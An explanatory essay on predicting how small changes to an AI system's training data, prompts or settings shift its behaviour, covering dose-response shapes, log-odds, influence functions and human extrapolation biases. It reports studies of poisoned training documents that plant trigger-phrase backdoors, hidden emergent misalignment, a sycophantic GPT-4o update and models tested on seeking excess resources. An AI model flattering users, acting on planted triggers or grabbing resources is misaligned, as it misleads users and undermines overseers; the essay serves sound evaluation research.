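# Predicting how small changes to an AI system alter its behaviour

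## What it means to extrapolate from a small change

Developers and evaluators of AI systems often use a small change to predict the effects of larger, repeated or combined changes. They might alter a little of a language model's training data, or add a line to its instructions, and measure how its behaviour shifts. The prediction is an extrapolation because it concerns conditions that nobody has measured yet.

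Suppose an evaluator replaces 5% of the examples in a training dataset with flawed ones and finds that the model gives harmful answers one percentage point more often. A client wants to know what would happen if half the examples were flawed. If the effect is proportional to the amount of flawed data, the increase would be ten points. That may be right, but the evaluator's single measurement is also consistent with an increase of one point or forty.

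Multiplying the effect of a small change would have given a wrong prediction in a real experiment close to this case. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small openly available model, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share with subtly harmful answers. Kaplan then asked the model whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. With 5% harmful answers, the rate of acceptable replies was 0.6 points lower than for the same model given equal training on only correct answers. Multiplying by ten predicts a 6-point drop at 50%. The measured drop was 0.9 points when the model reasoned step by step before replying, as it had in the 5% test, and 15.0 points when Kaplan switched the reasoning off.

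### Where people intervene

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its replies depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that nobody writes by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at them. In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some responses and penalise others. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as content filters and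 web search, release the product, and keep updating it, often with more fine-tuning.

Text can also change how a finished model behaves. A prompt is any input the model receives, and a system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator places before a user's conversation, for instance to keep replies short. Operators can also change settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers.

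An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of an AI system, such as its training data, prompt or settings. Changing the training data changes the model's weights, so it can affect any later answer on any subject. Changing a prompt doesn't change the weights, and it directly affects answers only while the text remains in the model's context.

### How evaluators measure a behaviour

A model often answers the same question differently each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. Evaluators therefore ask each question several times and count how often the behaviour appears. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It collects ten answers to each of ten questions, and a second AI model labels whether each answer shows the behaviour. The behaviour rate is the share of the 100 answers labelled "yes". On a test of that size, the one-point change in the opening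 example would be a single answer.

Testing a prompt only a few times can miss a behaviour entirely. If a model fails on 5% of attempts, three attempts will show no failure about 86% of the time, while a hundred attempts will show none less than 1% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that sampling 100 answers for each combination of prompt and setting revealed harmful responses that testing with one to three answers can easily miss.

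A behaviour rate also depends on the questions, settings and judge used to measure it. Kaplan's two figures for a 50% dose, for example, differ even though they come from the same weights.

### Dose and response

The dose is the measured size of an intervention, such as the share of training examples that someone altered. Choosing a unit for it means guessing which quantity matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models of four sizes on text that included documents planted to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 of these documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Measured as a percentage, the dose fell more than twentyfold with no loss of effect, although the number of planted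 documents stayed the same.

The response curve relates dose to the resulting change in behaviour. If the response is proportional, doubling the dose doubles the change, and the curve is a straight line through zero. The invented figures below show why measurements at two low doses cannot establish that a response is proportional. Each column gives the rise in a behaviour rate, in whole percentage points, and all four columns have the same values at the two doses the evaluator has measured.

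| Share of examples altered | Straight line | Levelling off | Threshold | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (measured) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% (measured) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| 100% | 20 | 6 | 60 | 0 |

A third measurement at 25% would hardly help, because the four curves are still within two points of each other there, and ordinary sampling noise could hide a difference that small. The curves diverge only at doses the evaluator has not tried.

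All of the bent shapes are worth taking seriously. We would expect a curve to level off if the first few altered examples teach the model most of what it can learn from such examples. A threshold is a dose below which behaviour changes little and above which it changes quickly. Kaplan's model behaved roughly this way with its reasoning on. Kaplan detected no change with up to 75% harmful data, but acceptable replies fell by 8.7 points at 90% and 12.1 points at 100%.

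In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced reversal, the least plausible-sounding outcome, with several kinds of training data. A model picked up a hidden behaviour when trained on a mixture of altered and clean examples, but showed little or none of it when every training example was altered. They propose that this happens because the model needs clean examples to connect the behaviour to a feature that all the altered examples have and the clean ones lack.

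### Percentages and log-odds

A rate cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it cannot keep changing by the same number of percentage points indefinitely. Statisticians often convert a rate p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale, 1% becomes −4.6, 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes +4.6. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a rate of 1% to 2.7%, 50% to 73% and 99% to 99.6%, so the same step changes the rate much more in the middle than near either end. If log-odds rise in proportion to the size of a change to the system, the rate follows an S-curve, and an evaluator who extends a straight line from its flat beginning will underestimate the later increase.

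Whether the effects of two changes add up also depends on the scale. Two changes are additive if their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects, and an interaction is the amount by which the joint effect differs from that sum. For example, suppose a behaviour starts at 1% and two prompt edits each add two units of log-odds. Either edit alone raises the rate to about 7%, a gain of 6 percentage points, so the separate gains sum to 12 points. Both together raise it to about 36%, a gain of nearly 35 points. The interaction is therefore about 23 points when measured in percentage points and zero when measured in log-odds.

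*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of changing the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B. One was to put up to 128 example exchanges in the prompt, in which the assistant played a certain persona. The other was to shift the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads. A statistical model that adds the effects of the two interventions in log-odds predicted the results well. The probability of an answer in keeping with the persona followed an S-curve, and around its steep part a slight adjustment of either intervention could change the behaviour abruptly.

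### Four inferences that people run together

Extrapolating from a small dose to a large one requires an assumption about the shape of the response curve, and it multiplies any error in the small measurement. In Kaplan's tests with reasoning on, the fall was 1.5 points at 1% harmful data, 0.6 at 5% and zero at 7.5%, and Kaplan could not distinguish any of the three results from zero. Straight lines drawn from zero through each result predict falls of 75 points, 6 points and zero at a 50% dose. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works through the same problem for scaling laws, the curves that developers fit to small training runs to predict how large ones will perform. An error in one small run shifts the forecast by an amount that depends on where that run sits among the others and how far the curve is extended. Far outside the data, the shift can be larger than the original error.

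Predicting the effect of a combination of changes from their separate effects requires those effects to be additive on some scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing many small changes separately, then merging them into one updated model. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, merged several changes that had each looked beneficial. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have combined to cause this. OpenAI did evaluate the merged model before launch but had no deployment test for this behaviour, so the case illustrates missing measurements as much as a mistaken assumption of additivity.

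What holds for one model or setting may also fail in another. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), versions of GPT-4o did much worse on both technical performance and safety once 10% of their fine-tuning data was incorrect, whereas Kaplan's model with reasoning on showed no detectable effect at 75%. The two studies differ in model, data and measure, and nobody can tell from the outside which difference matters. Sometimes changing the prompt is enough to change the result. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples, can stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data, so an evaluator who tests only ordinary prompts would record no effect from the flawed examples.

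Finally, an immediate effect may not last. An effect is dynamic if it depends on time, order or feedback as well as the size of the change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. The planted behaviour that Souly and colleagues studied weakened only slowly under further clean training. A test run right after either behaviour was introduced would not have revealed this difference.

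The client in the opening example may well need to make all four inferences at once: to a larger share of flawed data, to that data combined with a new system prompt, to a newer model, and to behaviour after the next update. Evidence that one inference is safe gives little support to the other three.

### Direction and size

A forecaster can be right about which way a behaviour will move and badly wrong about how far. The prediction "More harmful training data will make the model less well behaved" was correct wherever Kaplan detected a shift in the behaviour described above, but the shifts ranged from about 5 points to 43. Direction is also easier to predict, since a coin toss gets it right half the time whenever there is a real change. An operator with a fixed limit, such as a rise of no more than 5 points in harmful answers, needs to know the size of the change.

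The direction of a predicted change is therefore worth scoring separately. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does this for methods meant to identify which training examples shape a given behaviour. It first tests whether altering the chosen examples moves the behaviour in the predicted direction. It then tests separately whether altering them has more effect than altering randomly chosen examples.

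Even the direction of an effect does not always stay the same as a change gets larger. Adding some altered data can make a behaviour more common, while adding more makes it less common, so a prediction has to specify the starting amount. It also has to specify whether it concerns an average across questions or an individual question. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code in the training data, but the rate fell on some individual questions.

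### What makes a change small

People usually call a change small when little goes into it, whether that is examples, words or computing. Yet fine-tuning, which uses a tiny fraction of the data that pre-training does, largely determines how a model uses what it has learned. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. This is probably largely because such training often brings out something the model can already do, which takes far less data than teaching it from nothing.

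A short instruction can also have wide effects because the model reads the system prompt before every conversation, so one added line can affect every reply. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026, when the company added two sentences to its coding tool's system prompt to limit the length of replies. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, a broader set of tests showed a modest 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic immediately removed the sentences, which had lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes.

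Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) may have made the smallest intervention on record in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a partly trained neural network, nudged as little as one weight in the copy, and then trained both in exactly the same way. When they made the nudge early in training, the two networks reliably ended up with different solutions. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although this varied considerably between tasks, and in some cases more pre-training made a language model less stable. Two networks can diverge in this sense and still perform equally well, so the experiment shows how sensitive training is but doesn't establish that a user would notice a change in behaviour.

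## Theory: when a straight-line prediction is justified

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, which gives some reason to extend a straight line from the effect of a small change. Suppose the line touches the response curve at dose zero and has the same slope there. At dose x, the line's error is at most ½Mx², where M is the fastest rate at which the curve's slope changes (the largest absolute value of its second derivative) between zero and x. Halving the dose cuts this limit to a quarter or less.

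M depends on the whole range up to x, including doses that nobody has measured. Justifying a straight-line prediction therefore requires some other reason to think that the curve stays nearly straight. Researchers can derive one mathematically for simple statistical models, but mostly can't for large neural networks, where they have had to check by retraining.

### From one training example to a prediction

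Influence functions are the standard straight-line prediction for changes to training data. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to estimate, without refitting a model, how removing one data point would change it.

Suppose a model has N training examples. For each example z, the loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on z when its parameters are θ. Training searches for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss J(θ). If one example z is given a small extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε·ℓ(z, θ) instead, and the new solution is θ̂(ε). Each example starts with a weight of 1/N, so setting ε to −1/N removes z.

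At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

∇J(θ̂(ε)) + ε·∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H·(dθ̂/dε) + g = 0, and so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the example's loss at the trained parameters. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the shift larger in directions where the loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply. Removing the example means multiplying −H⁻¹g by −1/N, so the parameters should shift by about (1/N)·H⁻¹g.

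The last step is to choose a behaviour f(θ), such as the log-odds of a harmful answer, and multiply the shift by its slope:

predicted change in f = (1/N)·∇f·H⁻¹g

This is a first-order prediction, meaning that it keeps only the straight-line part of the change. It applies this approximation both to how the parameters respond to the data and to how the behaviour responds to the parameters.

For a group of examples, g becomes the sum of the members' gradients while H and ∇f stay the same, so the estimate for the group is exactly the sum of the estimates for its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, stress that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining. When a developer removes a group and retrains, the remaining data have a different Hessian, and the behaviour may not change linearly.

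### An example with exact answers

An average is about the simplest trained model. It has one parameter, chosen to minimise the total squared distance to the data points. Suppose n points have mean m, and we remove k of them whose own average is m + d. The remaining points sum to nm − k(m + d), and dividing by n − k shows that the mean moves by −kd/(n − k). The influence function predicts −kd/n. With 100 points and d = 1, the actual and predicted shifts compare as follows.

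| Points removed | True shift in the mean | First-order prediction | Share of the true shift missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0101 | −0.0100 | 1% |
| 10 | −0.111 | −0.100 | 10% |
| 25 | −0.333 | −0.250 | 25% |
| 50 | −1.000 | −0.500 | 50% |

The share of the change that a straight-line prediction misses always equals the fraction of the data removed. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, prove the same result for a simple Bayesian estimate of a mean.

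The prediction is too small because each remaining point gets more weight as others are removed, while the formula keeps dividing by the original 100. Measuring the effect of each single removal exactly and adding the results wouldn't fix this. If each of the 50 points is 1 above the mean, removing one of them alone shifts the mean by −1/99. Fifty such shifts add up to about −0.505, but removing all 50 together shifts the mean by −1.0. The difference of about −0.495 is an interaction between the removals, which arises even though the model has only one parameter and no randomness.

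When someone adds data, the error goes the other way. Adding 50 points that average 1 above the mean raises the mean by 0.33, but the first-order prediction is 0.50.

A single Newton step is a better approximation because it recalculates H for the remaining data. In the example, this replaces n with n − k and gives the exact answer. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that one Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here. People rarely use Newton steps on large models because each new group of removed data needs its own inverse Hessian, whereas influence functions reuse one.

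Rubinstein and Hopkins also worked out how the errors grow in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. When the model has p features and k of the n examples are removed at random, the influence and Newton estimates differ by around √(kp)·(k + p)/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The parameters themselves should move by roughly √(kp)/n, so the relative error is about (k + p)/n. Adding a parameter therefore increases the relative error about as much as removing another example.

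The proof assumes that k and p are both far below √n and that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys for training to settle in. A language model with billions of parameters is far from meeting these conditions.

### What happens with real data

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the approximation fail. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups of examples from each, ranging in size from 0.25% to 25% of the data. Most groups consisted of similar examples, since these should interact the most. Removing one of several near-identical examples changes little, because the model can still learn the same thing from the others, but removing all of them could change a lot.

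The estimates ranked the groups surprisingly well. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 means an identical order, was between 0.89 and 0.99. The estimated sizes were much less reliable and usually too small, as in the averages example. Koh and colleagues also showed that a good ranking isn't guaranteed, by constructing artificial data on which the influence estimate and the more accurate Newton estimate had opposite signs.

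Estimates like these can help someone choose which of several data sources to inspect first, but they are a poor way to check whether a change stays within a fixed limit.

The approximation can fail even when only a small share of the data is removed. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) found failures in ordinary linear regression with a single predictor when less than 1% of the points were dropped. One cause is masking, in which one outlier hides the effect of another. Removing either alone does little because the other still holds the fitted line in place. Only one of the methods they compared passed every test. It removes the most influential point, refits the model, and measures all the effects again before removing the next.

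A result can also be very sensitive to its data and still change in a straight line as the data change. Huang and colleagues cite a trial of small business loans in which dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to data from a loan trial of 16,560 households, and the first-order prediction was still adequate after they dropped the most influential 5%. The prediction was less reliable for models with a more complicated structure.

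### Neural networks, and which question the estimate answers

The derivation above holds only if the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it. A neural network's loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so people add a small "damping" term to make the calculation possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

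Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why. They compared influence estimates with the results of removing one example and retraining, and found close agreement for logistic regression but poor agreement for neural networks. They then split the discrepancy into five parts. Three of these explained most of it:

- Retraining starts from random weights, whereas the influence calculation starts from the weights of the finished model.
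- The damping term keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- Retraining can include extra training that the original model never had, and this changes the weights whether or not anyone removes an example.

The other two parts were the error from the straight-line approximation itself and numerical error in solving the equations. For most networks, both were at least ten times smaller. So for a single example, the straight-line prediction was fairly good at estimating the effect of small local changes, but poor at estimating the effect of retraining.

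The estimates do match a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the finished model would change if someone changed the weight on one training example while penalising any change in the model's other predictions and in its parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets the estimates the same way for language models.

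Earlier researchers had called influence estimates for neural networks fragile and erroneous. Bae and colleagues reply that the estimates accurately measure something other than the effect of retraining from scratch, and that this is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. Both positions seem partly right. A developer can use the estimates as a guide to the examples behind a strange answer, but not as a forecast of what would happen after deleting a dataset and training again from scratch.

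Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence estimate has no definite meaning until someone specifies the behaviour, the change to the data, and the training process that follows. They tested this on an image classifier simple enough that they could calculate the effects accurately. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave different results from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. Rankings based on a single training step were almost unrelated to rankings based on full re-optimisation. Better approximations can't resolve these disagreements, because the rankings measure different effects.

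The choice of behaviour made a large difference in an experiment on the language model Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues planted training examples that taught the model to answer certain questions wrongly when a trigger appeared, then tried to find those examples by estimating influence. They scored detection on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.1 and perfect detection gets 1. With one method, measuring influence on the score the model gave to the answer itself got 0.87, while measuring influence on the loss over the whole response got 0.48. Removing the top-ranked 10% of examples and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from about 81% to about 5%.

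### Fitting a line to many retrained models

Researchers can train many models on different subsets of the data and fit a line to the results, instead of deriving the line from one trained model. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did this in *Datamodels*, training 300,000 neural networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula with one coefficient per training image. The formula predicts how a network trained on a given subset would respond to that test image by adding up the coefficients of the images in the subset.

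On new random halves, the correlation between the predictions and the average response of 100 retrained networks was above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues also tested removals of 10 to 1,280 specific images, chosen in several ways, including for their large predicted effect. The formula hadn't been fitted to changes like these, but the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96. On a second dataset, of satellite images, it was 0.90.

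This is probably the best evidence that complicated training can have nearly additive effects, but it has important limits. Random halves of a dataset resemble each other, so training on them doesn't show what happens when a whole category is removed. The fitted coefficients also depended on the size of the subsets, and coefficients fitted at one size predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others. These networks took only about 17 seconds each to train, and doing the same with a large language model would take far too much compute.

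Ilyas and colleagues predicted the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one, rather than whether the answer was right, partly because a straight line fits a yes-or-no outcome badly. If removing images lowers the margin steadily, the answer stays right until the margin reaches zero and then flips, so an additive effect on the margin can look like a threshold in the answers. They estimated that for about half of the test images, removing a well-chosen 0.4% or so of the training set would be enough to flip the answer.

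### Adding interactions back in

Two papers from 2026 try to correct group estimates without retraining. Heo and colleagues keep the linear estimate of how the parameters shift, but use a quadratic approximation of how the behaviour depends on the parameters. If δ is the predicted shift in the parameters, their estimate adds ½·δᵀH_f·δ to the usual sum, where H_f is the Hessian of the behaviour, not of the training loss. This term is a sum of contributions, one from each pair of examples. When the behaviour is a loss, the contribution is typically positive for two examples that push the model in the same direction and negative for two that push it in opposite directions.

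The correction improved the rank correlation between predictions and actual retraining results in all six combinations of dataset and model tested, by as much as 0.67. The tests used groups of similar examples on which the plain sum tends to fail. The correction wouldn't help in the averages example, because the behaviour there is the parameter itself, so H_f is zero and the whole error comes from treating the training Hessian as fixed.

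The interaction term also helped when choosing training data for a language model. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 examples, 5% of a large pool, and tested it on seven tasks. Picking the examples with the best individual influence scores gave an average result of 57.31, worse than the 63.00 from picking at random. Adding the interaction term raised the average to 66.85. Individual scores probably did worse than random because the examples with the best scores tend to be similar to one another. In smaller experiments, selection by individual scores picked examples from only a few categories when few examples could be chosen.

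Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a summed estimate near zero may mean that every example in the group has little effect, or that large effects in opposite directions cancel out. They split each group into two clusters and adjusted the weight of each cluster's contribution, using the curvature of the group's own loss.

R² penalises errors in size as well as in order, and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Using two clusters instead of adjusting one weight for the whole group raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression model with 30% of its data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a small neural network with 1% removed. Both tests compared the predictions with the PBRF rather than with retraining, so a developer who plans to retrain from scratch shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

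All these methods also assume that the rest of the training data stays fixed, which is false for a system whose outputs become part of its later training data.

### When the scale bends the curve

Besides training, the choice of scale can produce curvature. A response that is straight in log-odds becomes an S-curve in percentages, and a line drawn from its flat beginning soon falls far below the curve. In the table below, each step of an intervention adds one unit of log-odds to a rate that starts at 1%, and an evaluator predicts later rates by extending a straight line from the first step.

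| Steps | Actual rate | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 (measured) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 17% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 36% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 60% | 9.4% |

Measuring a smaller first step more precisely would make the forecast worse. The slope of the rate p with respect to log-odds is p(1 − p), which rises from 0.0099 at a rate of 1% to 0.25 at 50%. A line with the exact slope at 1% predicts a rate of only about 6% after five steps.

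If the response is proportional in log-odds, we can convert the rates to log-odds, extend the line, and convert back, but that proportionality needs to be checked. In the simple classifier that Li and colleagues studied, first-order predictions still ranked examples well as the training step grew when the behaviour was the model's raw score for a label, but they got worse when it was the loss. This shows that a suitable scale can help, but the result may not carry over to a deep network, because the raw score in that classifier is linear in the parameters by construction.

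Changing the scale cannot straighten a curve that reverses direction. Log-odds, for example, rise and fall with the rate, so a curve that reverses in percentages also reverses in log-odds.

### All-or-nothing scores

Many tests of AI agents give credit only for a finished task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of them must be right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If the agent gets each step right with probability a, it finishes with probability a²⁰. Raising a from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the success rate from about 12% to 36%. An equal increase, from 0.80 to 0.85, lifts it from about 1% to 4%.

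Small tests make the change look even more sudden. At 80% accuracy per step, an evaluator who sets 50 of these tasks will see no successes more than half the time. After two equal improvements in accuracy, the agent finishes about one task in eight, so it may seem to have gained a new ability.

This arithmetic is the basis of an argument that some sudden jumps in AI performance are products of the metric. On this view, the underlying skill improves gradually, but a score that gives no credit for 19 correct steps out of 20 hides the progress until late. Researchers can test this by scoring the same attempts step by step. The scoring rule explains the jump if accuracy per step rises smoothly while the number of completed tasks jumps, but something else must have changed if accuracy per step jumps too.

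Other scoring rules bend the curve the opposite way. Suppose an attacker needs only one success in 20 independent attempts. If each attempt works 5% of the time, the attacker succeeds 64% of the time. Doubling the chance per attempt to 10% raises this only to 88%, whereas a straight-line prediction would double it to an impossible 128%.

The reply to the argument about metrics is that people often care about the outcome that jumps. Someone who uses an agent to break into a network gains little from 19 correct steps if the last one fails. If the success rate rises from 12% to 36%, there are three times as many break-ins, however smoothly the accuracy per step improved. This reply seems right, and it is compatible with the argument about metrics. That argument helps a forecaster decide where to look for early warning, such as in the accuracy per step, but it doesn't affect how much harm the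 jump does.

It therefore makes sense to forecast accuracy per step and convert the forecast into completed tasks, but the conversion requires further assumptions. The 12% figure depends on mistakes being independent. If the agent instead gets every step right on 90% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest, its average accuracy per step is still 0.90, but it finishes 90% of the tasks. Because the average is the same in both cases, an evaluator needs records of complete attempts to tell which one applies.

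## Psychology experiments: do people assume proportional effects?

People who estimate an effect without working it out often treat it as proportional to its cause, even when they have enough information to see that it isn't. Most of the evidence comes from students and members of the public, who judged things like fuel use, epidemics and the number of people in a shop. None of the experiments described here involved AI or AI evaluators, so applying their results to evaluators requires further argument.

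### Fuel and travel time

Switching from a car that does 10 miles per gallon to one that does 20 cuts the fuel used over 100 miles from 10 gallons to 5, a saving of 5 gallons. Going from 25 to 50 miles per gallon saves only 2. Fuel use is distance divided by miles per gallon, so the curve of fuel use against miles per gallon is steep for inefficient cars and nearly flat for efficient ones.

Larrick and Soll (2008) asked 77 college students to rank five changes of car by how much fuel they would save over 10,000 miles. Sixty per cent ranked them by the increase in miles per gallon, and 1 per cent by the actual saving. The top-ranked change was from 34 to 50 miles per gallon, which saves 94 gallons, although a change from 18 to 28 saves 198. In a second study, 74 students said how much they would pay for more efficient engines, and their prices also rose in a straight line with miles per gallon.

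People make a similar mistake about speed, known as the time-saving bias. In an experiment by Svenson (2008), people preferred a road scheme that raised the average speed from 70 to 110 km/h over one that raised it from 30 to 40 km/h, when the aim was to shorten journeys. Over 10 km, the preferred scheme saves about 3 minutes and the other saves 5. The preferred scheme also has the larger percentage increase in speed, so this result doesn't prove that people assume the time saved is proportional to the km/h gained. Some may compare percentages instead, as 10% of Larrick and Soll's students did in the ranking task.

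A common error can still cost people little money. *The Welfare Effects of Misperceived Product Costs* found the fuel-economy error in a survey of car owners' beliefs, but estimated that it costs consumers less than $4 per new vehicle.

### Exponential growth

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people five yearly values of a pollution index that grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, and asked for the value in the tenth year. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave an answer less than half that size.

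Early data suggest that people in such experiments may expect exponential growth to curve upwards, but far too shallowly, although researchers often say that people "linearise" it. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes people as applying a constant growth factor that is far too small, typically using less than a fifth of the true exponent. In the simplest version of the paper's model, using exactly a fifth would mean growth of 22% a year in the pollution index instead of 172%. Starting from the fifth value of 148, the index would reach about 400 in the tenth year. A straight line through the last two values would reach about 620, which is closer to the true value.

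Estimates of Covid-19 cases were closer to a straight line. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans online to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as we would expect if people drew a straight line through a curve. Participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

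A low forecast may not always be a mistake. Five values of a pollution index don't determine the next five, and most real exponential growth eventually levels off, so someone who guesses low may be reasoning sensibly from experience. This defence is weaker for the Covid-19 study, where participants were estimating what had already happened, and it fails for the fuel-economy tasks, where the question contained everything needed to calculate the answer.

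Evaluators usually want to know an intervention's effect, which is the difference between the outcomes with and without it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020) tested how well people estimate such a difference. Participants estimated how many cases an epidemic would produce under fast and slow growth, and how many cases a measure that slowed the growth would prevent. The number prevented should equal the difference between the other two estimates. Among people who answered the prevention question first, 66% in one version of the task and 76% in another gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two estimates. They underestimated the intervention's effect by more than their misjudgement of growth could explain.

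### Learning a curve from examples

The closest laboratory equivalent to an evaluator's problem is function learning, in which people see a series of inputs and outputs and then predict the output for a new input. In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues give the example of an anaesthetist who must predict how pain relief will vary with the dose.

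DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, taught 108 undergraduates how an unknown substance affects arousal. On each of 200 trials, a student saw a dose, predicted the level of arousal and then saw the correct answer. The doses ran only from 30 to 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. A third of the students were taught a straight-line relation, a third a curve that levelled off, and a third a curve that rose to a peak at a dose of 50 and then fell. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback, 30 of them for doses outside the range they had practised on.

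Inside that range, the students' predictions were off by an average of 3.2 units on a 250-unit scale. Outside it, their predictions moved in the right direction and roughly kept the shape of the curve, but had systematic errors. These errors were clearest for the peaked curve, whose true value is about 2 at both ends of the dose scale. A straight line continuing the curve's slope from the edge of the practised range reaches about 77. The average predictions, excluding seven students who didn't extend the curve at one or both ends, were 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end.

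Individual students differed widely from the averages. Some reproduced the peaked curve almost perfectly at doses they had never seen, while two repeated answers they had learned in practice. The students who learned the straight line guessed too low outside the practised range, which they wouldn't have done if they had worked out the rule and applied it. DeLosh and colleagues compared four models of learning. In the most accurate one, people remember individual examples and extend a straight line from the nearest ones when they need a new answer.

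These students overestimated both curved relations, whereas people usually underestimate exponential growth. Assuming a straight line can therefore make people guess too high or too low, depending on which way the curve bends.

Byun (1995), in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people tended to fall back on their prior knowledge when extrapolating, even after learning the training examples very well. When the trend is a straight line, though, people can extrapolate well. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias.

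### Quantities that build up over time

Misjudging how something accumulates is a different error from misjudging a curve, and it matters more for dynamic effects. Suppose a developer adds 100 flawed examples to a training dataset one month, 80 the next and 60 the month after, and removes none. The number added each month is falling, but the total has risen to 240. It will keep rising until the developer removes examples at least as fast as they add new ones.

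*Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) reports an experiment in which 173 graduate students, mostly at MIT, saw a graph of how many people entered and left a shop each minute for half an hour. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96%) and left (95%). Only 44% could say when the most people were inside, and 31% when the fewest were.

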